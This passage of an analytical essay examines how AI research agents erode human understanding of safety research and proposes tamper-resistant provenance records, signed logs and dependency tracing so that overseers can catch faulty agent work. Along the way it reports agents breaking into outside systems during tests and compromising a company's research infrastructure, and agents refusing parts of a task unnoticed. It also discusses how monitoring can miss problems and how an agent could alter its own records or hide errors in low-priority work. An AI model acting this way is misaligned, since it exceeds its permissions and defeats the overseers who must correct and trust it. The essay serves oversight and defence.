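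Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the metrics Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures whether staff understand the work. The closest is how often people step in while an agent is working, but a person who hasn't read any of the work can still send it back because a test failed. A person can also approve work that Claude "leads" and not understand it.

Some loss of familiarity is harmless. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software that mostly behaves as intended without writing the machine-level instructions themselves. The analogy is fair for routine code, but a compiler, which translates code into those instructions, follows exact rules and rarely makes mistakes. An agent told to remove malformed conversations has to decide what "malformed" means. In the invented deception study, someone who had read a few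 dozen of the conversations would have been much better able to question that decision.

### Attention

The clearest evidence of overload comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the code changes merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90 percent of changes to AI.

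Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. The added changes were also larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. They may be checking the code less carefully and also learning less about it, since developers become familiar with each other's code partly by reviewing it.

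The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is reassuring about code quality, and perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But if the rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of faulty changes doubles too. These measures also count only faults that someone noticed, which is a bigger limitation for safety findings than for commercial software.

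AI development shows signs of the same strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments were far rarer on code from automated accounts.

People inside AI companies now see only a tiny fraction of what agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached people. Monitors also blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that the company analysed that month. 杨 notes in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that this blocking rate is not a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour.

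Fifty transcripts a week could be enough if nearly all the flags are false alarms and the system passes on the serious ones, but this is hard to confirm. Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the system had dismissed and found nothing serious. They could then be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the dismissed transcripts were serious, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read. But 1 percent of 100,000 is 1,000 transcripts a week. To lower the limit to ten a week, staff would have to read more than 25,000.

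Monitoring of this kind is also aimed mainly at misbehaviour, and an agent can ruin a study without misbehaving. For example, discarding 60 conversations would look like routine data cleaning. People can miss more obvious problems too. According to a summary of an Anthropic report, carried by the investment platform Webull, Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

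### Illusions of understanding

People who know they don't understand a result can at least treat it with caution. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI may remove this protection by making scientists think they understand more than they do. They warned that scientists could produce more research while understanding less.

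Messeri and Crockett described several illusions. Scientists may mistake an AI system's ability to predict or explain something for their own understanding of it. They may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat AI as free of any point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. The illusion about hypotheses seems especially relevant to safety research. Agents do best on failures that already have benchmarks, so a lab could make rapid progress on those and believe it had covered the important risks.

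The argument was conceptual, and the relevant trials give it mixed support. In the Trio experiment, people who used AI rated their own learning lower than people who worked without it, so they had at least some idea of what they had missed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a study of essay writing in which people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays, but also felt less ownership of them. But the developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, although this was a mistake about speed rather than understanding. None of these trials had researchers judge a finding they were about to rely on.

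Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. Together, the team would need to thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and to know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain a model's behaviour more deeply than the field can. If they failed, work on that project and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem.

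An auditor of the deception study could ask what happened to the 60 missing conversations and would soon learn whether anyone on the team knew. A team might still explain a bad decision fluently, so passing the audit wouldn't show that the research was correct. The prospect of an audit could also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them. But Bodkin and colleagues haven't tried the audits at an AI company, and a company under commercial pressure would have reason to resist a test that could halt its releases.

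### What could make up for the losses?

Chan and colleagues also say automation might improve oversight, partly because agents leave much fuller logs than people do. Anthropic had to depend on such logs after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep of 481 million transcripts that flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

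Without logs, the January incident might never have been discovered. But finding it still took seven months, even though a break-in is fairly distinctive. Flawed research leaves subtler traces, which is one reason Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did so badly even with full transcripts.

AI can also help people understand its work by explaining it. The Trio trial offers some support for this, since people who asked for explanations learned more, although they weren't a random group. In safety research, though, the explanation comes from the system whose work is being checked. If the agent had classified the 60 conversations as malformed, it would give a clear and convincing reason for removing them, even if the classification was an honest mistake. Its explanation would help a researcher learn what the code does, but the researcher would still have to open some of the conversations to see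 whether the reason was true.

A third reply is that agents free people to spend more time checking. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and in it developers produced more but review became less thorough. This isn't very surprising, because the company had set a target for output. A safety team could reserve some of the time it saves for review, but it would have to protect that time. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could easily spend it on advancing capabilities instead.

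Automated checking is the most convincing reply where it applies. A program can rerun an analysis or confirm that a reported number came from the right experiment, and it doesn't become less reliable as the volume of work grows. Much of safety research is too fuzzy to check this way, but simple checks can still help people decide where to look. In the deception study, a few lines of code could list the discarded conversations, and someone could read them in an afternoon.

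## What would a record of each contribution contain?

No one can read the 60 discarded conversations unless the team kept them and knows which step removed them. A provenance record that shows this needs about eight fields, and existing tools fill in only some of them. The most common method, asking authors, captures very little.

### Why disclosure falls short

Most leading journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, but hardly any authors do. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, He and Bu (2025) looked at 5,114 journals. About 70 percent had an AI policy in January 2025, nearly always one that required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. AI text spread about as fast in journals with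 a policy as in journals without one.

The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The estimated share of AI text was by then roughly 17 percent, about 40 times as high. He and Bu interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use, but the ratio compares a share of text with a share of papers. If many authors had AI write only a few paragraphs, there would be more than 40 papers with AI text for each disclosure.

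Not all of the authors counted as not disclosing AI use broke a rule. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, and a few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form instead. Some publishers exempt "light editing", which a critic quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* points out has no clear boundaries. Authors may also worry that reviewers will judge their paper more harshly if they disclose AI use. Many ICML reviewers similarly didn't disclose their own AI use when it was banned. The disclosure rate is probably higher now than in early 2025, but it would have to be far higher to be a useful measure of what AI does.

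Honest disclosures are often vague, too. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), a study of students' programming projects, distinguishes disclosure, where a student names an AI tool, from attribution, where the student also states what the tool did. In the invented deception study, "we used an AI agent for coding and data analysis" would be true but wouldn't help anyone find the 60 conversations.

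### Checklists and contributor roles

A checklist can record more detail. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, invited papers with an AI system as the lead author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) explains that authors had to rate AI's involvement in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. The ratings were A (at least 95 percent human), B (mostly human), C (mostly AI) and D (at least 95 percent AI).

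Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3 percent had a D for every stage, compared with 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. But 14.9 percent is only about seven papers, so the difference could be due to chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of both groups (56.7 percent of complete submissions and 55.3 percent of accepted papers).

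The differences between stages are more informative. The science news site Scimex reports that AI did almost all of the hypothesis development in less than a third of submissions, but almost all of the writing in more than half. Agents4Science also combines the four ratings into a score out of 12 on its *Paper Submissions* page, which hides these differences. A paper with a human idea and AI-written text could get the same total as one with an AI idea and human-written text.

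The authors also chose the ratings themselves, and there is no agreed definition of what the percentage measures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes one accepted paper as 95 percent autonomous, although people had selected the ideas, guided the agent during the work and toned down the paper's claims. The human share would surely be larger if it were measured by counting decisions. Authors at this conference had a reason to exaggerate AI's role, whereas most authors have a reason to play it down.

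CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles, divides the work on a paper more finely. It has separate roles for tasks such as conceptualization, software, formal analysis, validation and supervision, and journals use it to show which author did what. But journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so a CRediT statement has no entry for an agent. A researcher who told an agent to clean the data would be listed under "data curation", just like one who had cleaned it by hand.

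The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* guidance similarly names the human as the author of code even if an AI tool drafted some of it, as long as the person made the substantive creative choices. This is a sensible way to settle who is responsible, but it doesn't record how the work was produced.

### Labels on code

Most programmers store code with Git, which saves each batch of changes (a commit) with a message. Some coding agents add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message. This label applies to the whole commit, so it can't separate the agent's lines from a person's. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes labels that also include the agent's responses and its role, such as fixing bugs. One open-source project quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) has contributors choose one of three levels of AI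 involvement, but the lowest level covers both work with AI suggestions and work without AI.

Labels are easy to leave out. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text, and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets them switch its label off. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56 percent of the changes proposed in 2026 had a disclosure. A high disclosure rate can also mislead. In one project, half of the year's commits had a disclosure, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

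Software can't reliably restore a missing label. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits, hid the agents' labels and trained detectors to find the agents' work. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86 percent of the time. But agents had made only 6 percent of the commits, so at most a third of the commits that a detector flagged were known to be an agent's. Some of the rest may have been agents' work that nobody had labelled. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change, which a programmer can easily alter.

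Linux kernel developers tried requiring a label that named the AI tool and its exact version. In July 2026, Corbet's *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the labels. Another developer suggested instead listing what the LLM had done, such as design, code or tests. Layton wanted to drop the rule, since not everyone followed it and it wasn't clear what the information was for. The September version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance had the shorter label, and by November the guidance no longer asked for one.

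That may be reasonable for code that maintainers can judge by reading it. Safety researchers have much more reason to record the exact model, because copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and a company may later discover that a particular version was unreliable.

Newer tools label individual lines of code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording whether each line came from a person, an AI system or both, which model was used, and where to find the conversation that produced it. The model and the conversation are optional, so a valid record can contain little more than the fact that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. Cursor also doesn't specify where to store the records or what should happen to them when programmers reorganise a project's history.

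Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, deals with most of these gaps. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI marks the lines that changed. When programmers later combine or rewrite commits, it updates the marks, though it misses a few operations, such as renaming a file with Git's own command. It attributes any edits between the agent's actions to a person, so it would presumably credit someone with code they pasted in from a chatbot in a browser.

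Even perfect line labels would miss much of what matters in research. In the deception study, they could show that an agent wrote the line of code that filters out malformed conversations, but not that the line removed 60 of them, because that happened only when the program ran.

### Following the data

Other standards are for recording how data and files move through a process. PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, describes a process in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as data files, and activities use some entities to produce others. An "agent" in PROV is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, and one agent can act on behalf of another. In the deception study, the filtering step is an activity that used a file of 1,000 conversations and produced a file of 940. The research agent carried out this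 step on behalf of a researcher.

A PROV record can be as detailed as its users like. But PROV is only a vocabulary, so the record will be wrong if the person or program that writes it leaves out an input.

In-toto, a framework for protecting software from tampering, adds a way to check the record. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. At every step, software lists the files that go in and come out, with a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and signs the list. Anyone can check that the files entering one step are the same ones that left the step before. If each conversation had its own file, the lists for the filtering step would show 1,000 files going in and 940 coming out, but if the conversations were all in one file, the lists would show only that the file had changed.

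SLSA is a related set of security levels for records of how software was built. The first level requires that a record exists. At the second, the service that built the software signs the record, and at the third it also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. Neither in-toto nor SLSA checks whether a step was a good idea, so a step that dropped the wrong 60 conversations would still pass if it was authorised and correctly signed.

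### Watermarks

Some AI companies have begun to watermark the text their models generate. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that Anthropic introduced text watermarks with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic did this to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many older models that now add watermarks too.

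Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermarking method. When several next words would be equally good, a model normally chooses among them at random. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance.

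The check needs a fair amount of text. As a simplified example, suppose each free choice matches the key half the time in ordinary text and 60 percent of the time in Claude's. A passage by Claude with 25 free choices would have about 15 matches, but ordinary text would have at least that many about one time in five. With 400 free choices, Claude's passage would have about 240 matches, and ordinary text would have at least that many less than once in 20,000 times. Code is difficult to watermark because it often has to be exact, which leaves few free choices.

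A detected watermark means only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Claude may have written it, heavily edited it or translated it from a person's original. The lack of a watermark means even less, because rewriting can remove it and other companies' models don't use Anthropic's key. OpenAI's marking was mainly for images and audio in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic restricts its detector to selected organisations. Watermarks would mostly help a safety team find reports in which someone forgot to record Claude's part.

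### Eight fields

*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full record. It proposes storing the model and its version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and the human edits, along with a short card that summarises them. However, its sample card gives little detail on two points that matter a lot for safety research. The card identifies the model only as "LLaMA 3.1 (8B parameter family)", and its entry on human oversight is one sentence stating that the authors verified all interpretations, claims and references, without specifying who verified what or how.

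A record that combines the useful parts of these mechanisms has eight fields. The last column of the table gives example entries for the filtering step of the deception study, in the version where the agent proposed the exclusion and a researcher approved it.

| Field | What to store | Entry for the filtering step |
|---|---|---|
| Item | What the contribution created, changed or removed, with a hash | Removal of 60 of 1,000 conversations, with a list of the 60 |
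| Phase | One of Epoch AI's six phases, or review | Analyse |
| Maker | The person, or the model's exact version and settings | The research agent's model version and settings |
| Instructions | The request, plus any standing instructions | "Remove malformed conversations and score the rest" |
| Automation level | AL0 to AL5 | AL4 |
| Inputs | Every item that this one depends on | The raw conversations and the filtering code |
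| Checks | Who checked what, and how | Researcher B approved it along with 29 other changes and opened none of the 60 |
| Log | A link to the full log | The agent's session, from request to approval |

The record includes the instructions because they show how much the agent decided for itself. For example, the agent had to define "malformed" when told to "remove malformed conversations", but it would not have had to if told to "remove conversations with fewer than two messages". The automation level is the most subjective field, since Anthropic's staff often disagreed about such ratings. But anyone who doubts a rating can use the other fields and the log to make their own.

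Exact model versions can be awkward to record. In the kernel debate, the developer Theodore Tso pointed out that some contributors may use unreleased models whose names are secret (quoted in Chehab, 2026). The same is true of much safety research inside AI companies. An internal codename would be enough, as long as it always refers to the same trained model.

Checking work is also a contribution, so each check needs its own record. For example, if an AI reviewer approved an agent's decision to exclude something, the reviewer's model version matters as much as the agent's.

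Deciding what should count as one item is harder. An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a separate entry for each would make the filtering step hard to find. A workable rule would be to add an entry whenever there is a change to something a later result depends on, including when something is removed. For any step that handles data, the entry should include how many cases went in and how many came out.

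### One result, from idea to figure

The full record of a published result is a chain of these entries. In the deception study, the result is the sentence in the report that gives the rate of deception as 1.6 percent. The chain behind it might look like this, with the instructions and logs left out to save space.

| No. | Item | Phase | Made by | Level | Depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
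| 1 | Question: does the new model hide its mistakes? | Decide | Researcher A | AL0 | – | Team discussed it |
| 2 | Scenarios, definition of deception, model version to test, 2 percent pass mark | Design | Researcher A | AL1 | 1 | Researcher B read them all |
| 3 | Evaluation code | Build | Agent, with 200 lines by A | AL4 | 2 | B read the scoring code; automatic tests passed |
| 4 | 1,000 conversations | Run | Agent | AL4 | 2, 3 | A program counted them |
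| 5 | Removal of 60 conversations | Analyse | Agent | AL4 | 3, 4 | B approved it with 29 other changes, opened none of the 60 |
| 6 | Rate of deception: 15 of 940, or 1.6 percent | Analyse | Agent | AL4 | 2, 3, 5 | A program repeated the calculation |
| 7 | Sentence in the report | Communicate | Agent, edited by A | AL3 | 6 | A compared it with item 6 |

Someone who started from the published sentence and followed the "depends on" column would reach the exclusion in two steps. The record also has to identify both the model that did the research and the model under test. Item 2 identifies the model under test. Without it, nobody could tell whether the result still applied after that model was trained further.

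The first two entries are the weakest. An agent's work leaves files and commands behind, but the definition of deception may have come from a conversation, and that conversation will appear in the record only if someone writes it down.

### What makes a record trustworthy

The disclosure rates suggest that people would leave many of these fields blank if they had to fill them all in by hand. Software can record most of them while the agent works, including the model version, the instructions, and the input and output files. It can also record part of the checking, such as whether researcher B opened any of the 60 conversations, though opening a conversation doesn't prove that anyone read it. People would still have to add a line or two about their own decisions, and they should do this at the time, before they know how the study turns out.

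A digital signature makes later changes to a record detectable. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the record's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the contents have not changed. Agentdiff, an open-source tool for labelling agents' code, signs each of its records this way. But a signed record can still be false, and an agent with access to the key could sign any record. SLSA's third level addresses this problem for software builds, and research records likewise need a signing key that the agent cannot access.

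Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal whether an entry is missing. One solution is for every entry to include the hash of the one before it, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the store could rebuild the whole chain, but an outside party that regularly received the latest hash could detect the change. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft internet standard for signed labels on code, plans to use a transparency log, which works on a similar principle, but leaves the design to a future document.

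It also matters where the record is stored. By default, Git AI keeps its notes in the same repository as the code. This is convenient because the notes travel with the code, but an agent that can freely change the repository could probably change the notes too.

AI companies can't assume that their agents will stay within the systems meant for them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then placed significant additional restrictions on the service used for training. OpenAI did not report that the agents had altered any research records. But if an agent controls the system that holds its records, investigators need evidence from somewhere the agent couldn't reach to confirm that the records are intact.

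A company could get such evidence from the service that runs the model, since every instruction to the agent and every reply passes through it. The service could write a log to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes, using credentials that no agent has. The research environment would keep a second log of files and commands. An agent that tampered with it would leave a mismatch between the two logs.

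## What would such records let overseers catch?

Provenance records would help overseers most after someone has found a fault, because they show what else the fault affects. They would be much less useful for finding the fault. Even records that nobody has tampered with help only if someone searches them, and people in other fields have often ignored comparable records that were kept for years.

### Recalling faulty work

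Suppose a company has eight pieces of work on a new model's honesty and security. Version X of a research agent labelled 1,000 example conversations as honest or deceptive, and other work builds on those labels.

| No. | Item | Made by | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 example conversations, labelled honest or deceptive | Agent, version X | – |
| 2 | Conversations from a staff trial of the new model | People | – |
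| 3 | Grader that reads a conversation and looks for deception | Agent, version Y | 1 |
| 4 | Lie detector that reads the model's internal activity | Agent, version Y | 1 |
| 5 | Rate of deception in the staff trial, by grader and by detector | Agent, version Y | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Test of resistance to jailbreaks | People | – |
| 7 | Conclusion: the model rarely deceives users | People | 5 |
| 8 | Conclusion: the detector would catch deception after release | People | 4 |

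Staff then discover that version X usually labelled half-truths as honest. To find what this affected, a program lists everything version X made, then keeps adding items that depend on anything in the list until there are none left to add. It starts with item 1, then adds 3 and 4, then 5 and 8, and finally 7. Both conclusions about deception are now in doubt, while items 2 and 6 are unaffected. The report behind item 8 might never mention the labelled conversations, so a search for their name could miss it.

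An item on the list isn't necessarily wrong. Staff would correct the labels, rebuild the grader and the detector, and measure the rate of deception again. If the rate hardly changed, item 7 would still hold.

Medical researchers have had to do this kind of search largely by hand. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials and screened their 82,398 citations. It found 847 systematic reviews that pooled data from 312 of the trials, and 60 trained student volunteers extracted the numbers. In 68 of the reviews, removing the retracted trials substantially changed at least one result, and 157 guideline documents had drawn on those 68. With a "depends on" field, a program could have traced these links almost instantly. Most of the pooled results held up without the retracted trials,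 though 8.4 percent reversed direction and 16 percent changed in statistical significance.

Overseers can also follow the same links from a bad result back to its cause. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) applies this to an AI agent that makes decisions for a 3D printer at each layer, where one error can spoil later layers. Its record connects each decision to the prompt, the inputs and the earlier decisions behind it.

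Badly designed records may not help overseers trace a flaw. Log4j is a free component for logging what a program does, and thousands of software packages include it. When a severe flaw in it became public in December 2021, nobody had a full list of the affected systems. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Some organisations had "software bills of materials", which list the components in a program. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, and none reported using them to find the flaw. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers, which made automatic searching difficult. The Board recommended improving them. Research records would also need a fixed format for programs to search them.

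### Discounting evidence from a common source

In the example, the grader and the detector both find little deception. The grader reads the conversation and the detector reads the model's internal activity, but both learned from labels that treated half-truths as honest. They could therefore miss the same lies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

An overseer could look for this problem before anyone knew that the labels were bad. They would list the studies that support a conclusion, trace each one back to its makers and inputs, and group those that share a model family, a dataset or a definition. They would then count each group as fewer independent studies than it contains. For example, if six of eight supporting studies came from one model family and their errors had an average correlation of 0.6, the formula for the effective number of judgements would count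 those six as only 1.5 independent studies. The record can show which six share a model family, but the correlation has to be estimated by testing the models on questions with known answers.

Biologists have sometimes treated results as independent when they came from the same source. In 2001, researchers showed that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct line of prostate cancer cells, was identical to another line called PC-3. *The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) describes a paper in which researchers repeated their ALVA-31 work on PC-3 to make sure the results weren't peculiar to one type of cell. Because the two lines were identical, they had tested the same cells twice.

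A large number of studies can also be less reassuring than it seems. One review that Xu and colleagues reanalysed had combined 19 trials of two drugs for nausea after surgery. Removing the retracted trials left only three and reversed the direction of the estimate, although three trials were too few to show which drug was better. Retractions also cluster by researcher. *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (Chipman, 2026) reports that six people accounted for 22 percent of the retracted trials in a study of about 1,300. This is a good reason to group evidence by who produced it, even when each study looks sound.

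### Deciding what to check

Suppose a team can review 25 of the 100 experiments its agents run each week. Its records show that agents led 60 of the 100, that nobody opened the data behind 40 of those 60, and that a release decision depends on 12 of those 40. A random sample of 25 would include only about three of the 12. With the records, reviewers can check all 12 and still have time for 13 others.

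They should pick the other 13 at random, because ratings of autonomy are subjective and stakes are hard to judge in advance. An agent that wanted to hide something would also have reason to hide it in work that the rule gives low priority.

Records also help with review. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw in projects by automated research systems. Its accuracy rose from 51 percent, about the same as guessing, when it saw only the paper to 74 percent when it also saw the logs and code. With this added material, it caught 78 percent of the flawed projects, up from 47 percent, and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones, down from 44 percent.

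That is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The auditor knew which flaw to look for in each project, half of the projects had it, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws. If serious flaws were rare, most of the auditor's flags would be false alarms, as in audits for sabotage.

It is less clear how much an organised record adds to raw logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents for errors. One agent's work had structured provenance, another's came as notebooks and transcripts, and the third's was an unstructured folder of logs, code and data. But the claims differed too, so one agent's errors may simply have been easier to spot. A cleaner test would give auditors the same claims with and without the structure.

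### Learning which work goes wrong

Once a company has found enough errors, it can compare them by model version, phase of research and type of check. If version X made a fifth of the contributions but half of the errors, staff would have reason to recheck the rest of its work. They might also learn that an AI reviewer catches coding mistakes but rarely flags questionable exclusions of data.

Comparing the number of errors found in each model's work can mislead if reviewers recheck more of one model's work than another's. Suppose two models each make a serious error in 10 percent of their contributions, and reviewers find every error in the work they recheck. If they recheck 80 percent of the first model's work and 20 percent of the second's, they will find errors in 8 percent of the first model's contributions and 2 percent of the second's, so the second model will look four times as reliable.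 To avoid this, the company needs to recheck a random sample of each model's work and record the checks that found nothing.

Errors also take time to find. The retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied had been in print for a median of 21 months before retraction. A new model would look better than an old one just because people had less time to find its mistakes, so a fair comparison would use work of the same age. Staff may also give the hardest tasks to the best model or the closest checks to the riskiest work, which could make that model and those checks look worse than they are.

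A company would need to recheck about 430 contributions from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, it would need to recheck more than 23,000 from each. A company could therefore learn a lot from the records about common mistakes but little about rare ones, even if they were serious.

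### Warnings that people ignored

All four uses assume that someone acts on the record, but evidence from other fields suggests that people often don't. Of the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues found, 38 percent came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used. Only 5 percent of reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

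Researchers often cite retracted papers even when a warning is available. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) took a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that other works had cited 53 percent of them at least a year after retraction. The catalogue used for the count marked 392 of the 397 as retracted. A citation can be a criticism, but in *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited papers after their retraction and found that only 5.4 percent acknowledged it. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that 76 of 120 retracted papers still attracted citations a year or more later. Publishers had clearly labelled about 82 percent of the official versions, but copies elsewhere may carry no label.

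Machine-learning datasets are a closer parallel to safety research. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that researchers used two withdrawn collections of images of people, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal. Copies and modified versions remained easy to find. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) discusses six prominent withdrawals, three of which came with no stated reason. Researchers who don't know why a dataset was withdrawn can't judge whether the reason affects their own studies.

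Telling researchers that they have cited a retracted paper doesn't seem to do much to prevent further citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre ran a randomised trial, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, that sent 246,749 emails about nearly 8,000 retracted papers. Over the following year, those papers received about as many new citations as a similar group of papers that no emails were sent about. Ignorance was part of the problem, since 81 percent of the recipients who replied hadn't known about any of the retractions. But the emails went to people who had already cited the papers, and many new citations probably came from others.

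Warnings at the moment of use look more promising. Some journals ask biologists to look up an official identifier for each cell line on a website that displays a warning if the line is misidentified or contaminated. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, found that 3.3 percent of the cell lines in papers with these identifiers were on the list of problem lines, compared with 8.6 percent in the wider literature. Authors who include identifiers may be more careful anyway, although the journals they published in were no better than average. Editors can also screen manuscripts. *Cell line authentication* reports that one journal that required proof of identity checked 4,138 cell lines in 747 manuscripts and found that 5.2 percent were misidentified. About 65 percent of the submissions arrived without valid documents.

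AI systems may pay more attention to such warnings than people do. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of official texts and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53 percent of the time. When labels gave dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time. The test was easy because the labels nearly stated the answer, but the result suggests that a research agent would probably heed a clear warning attached to a faulty dataset.

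An AI company could go further and have its software refuse to load a recalled dataset unless a named person overrides the block. Log4j shows why a warning alone might not be enough. According to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), about 13 percent of Log4j downloads in 2025, or about 40 million, were of vulnerable versions, although safe versions had been available for nearly four years. Systems that nobody had updated probably made many of these downloads automatically.

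### What a complete record would miss

A step can be perfectly documented and still be wrong. In 2013, the Log4j team followed its standard process in accepting a feature that caused a security flaw. The code was public, but nobody reported the flaw until November 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers who ran the project had no such reviewer. More documentation wouldn't have helped. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, gives a more ordinary example, in which a reviewer notices late in a project that a table uses the wrong denominator for some variables. The record would help the team find every result that used those figures, but only after the reviewer had noticed the error.

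A recorded check may be no more than a signature. *TRACE* requires the check to be independent of the agent that did the work, and calls for the reviewer to see the important choices the agent made. Both rules are sensible, but a reviewer could still approve the work without thinking about it. A company could test whether reviewers read what they approve by occasionally planting a known error and seeing whether they report it.

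Ideas are even harder to trace. Suppose a researcher discusses the meaning of deception with a chatbot one evening and writes a definition the next morning. The record would credit only the researcher, who might sincerely agree that no AI was involved. If three teams did this with the same model, their studies could share a flawed definition while the records listed three independent human authors. Overseers might notice the similarity by comparing the definitions, but not from the dependency graph.

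Records can also contain false entries. Horbach and Halffman found 32,755 papers based on misidentified cell lines, with more than 500,000 citations between them. These papers generally named the cells used, but the names were wrong, usually because the error went back to the source of the line. In 1967 Stanley Gartler showed that a fast-growing line called HeLa had displaced the original cells in 18 other lines. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that his colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment. Only testing the cells can correct such a label. The equivalent for research agents is to compare entries with evidence from outside the record, such as file hashes and the logs of the service that runs the model. That would expose a false model version or a swapped dataset, but not a false reason for a decision.

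### Judging work on its merits

The strongest objection to tracking origins is that a result is right or wrong regardless of who produced it. Attention to origins could lead reviewers to dismiss good work because an AI did it, or to trust bad work because a respected laboratory did. Reputation can mislead. Chipman notes that some of the researchers with the most retracted trials were also among the most cited in their fields.

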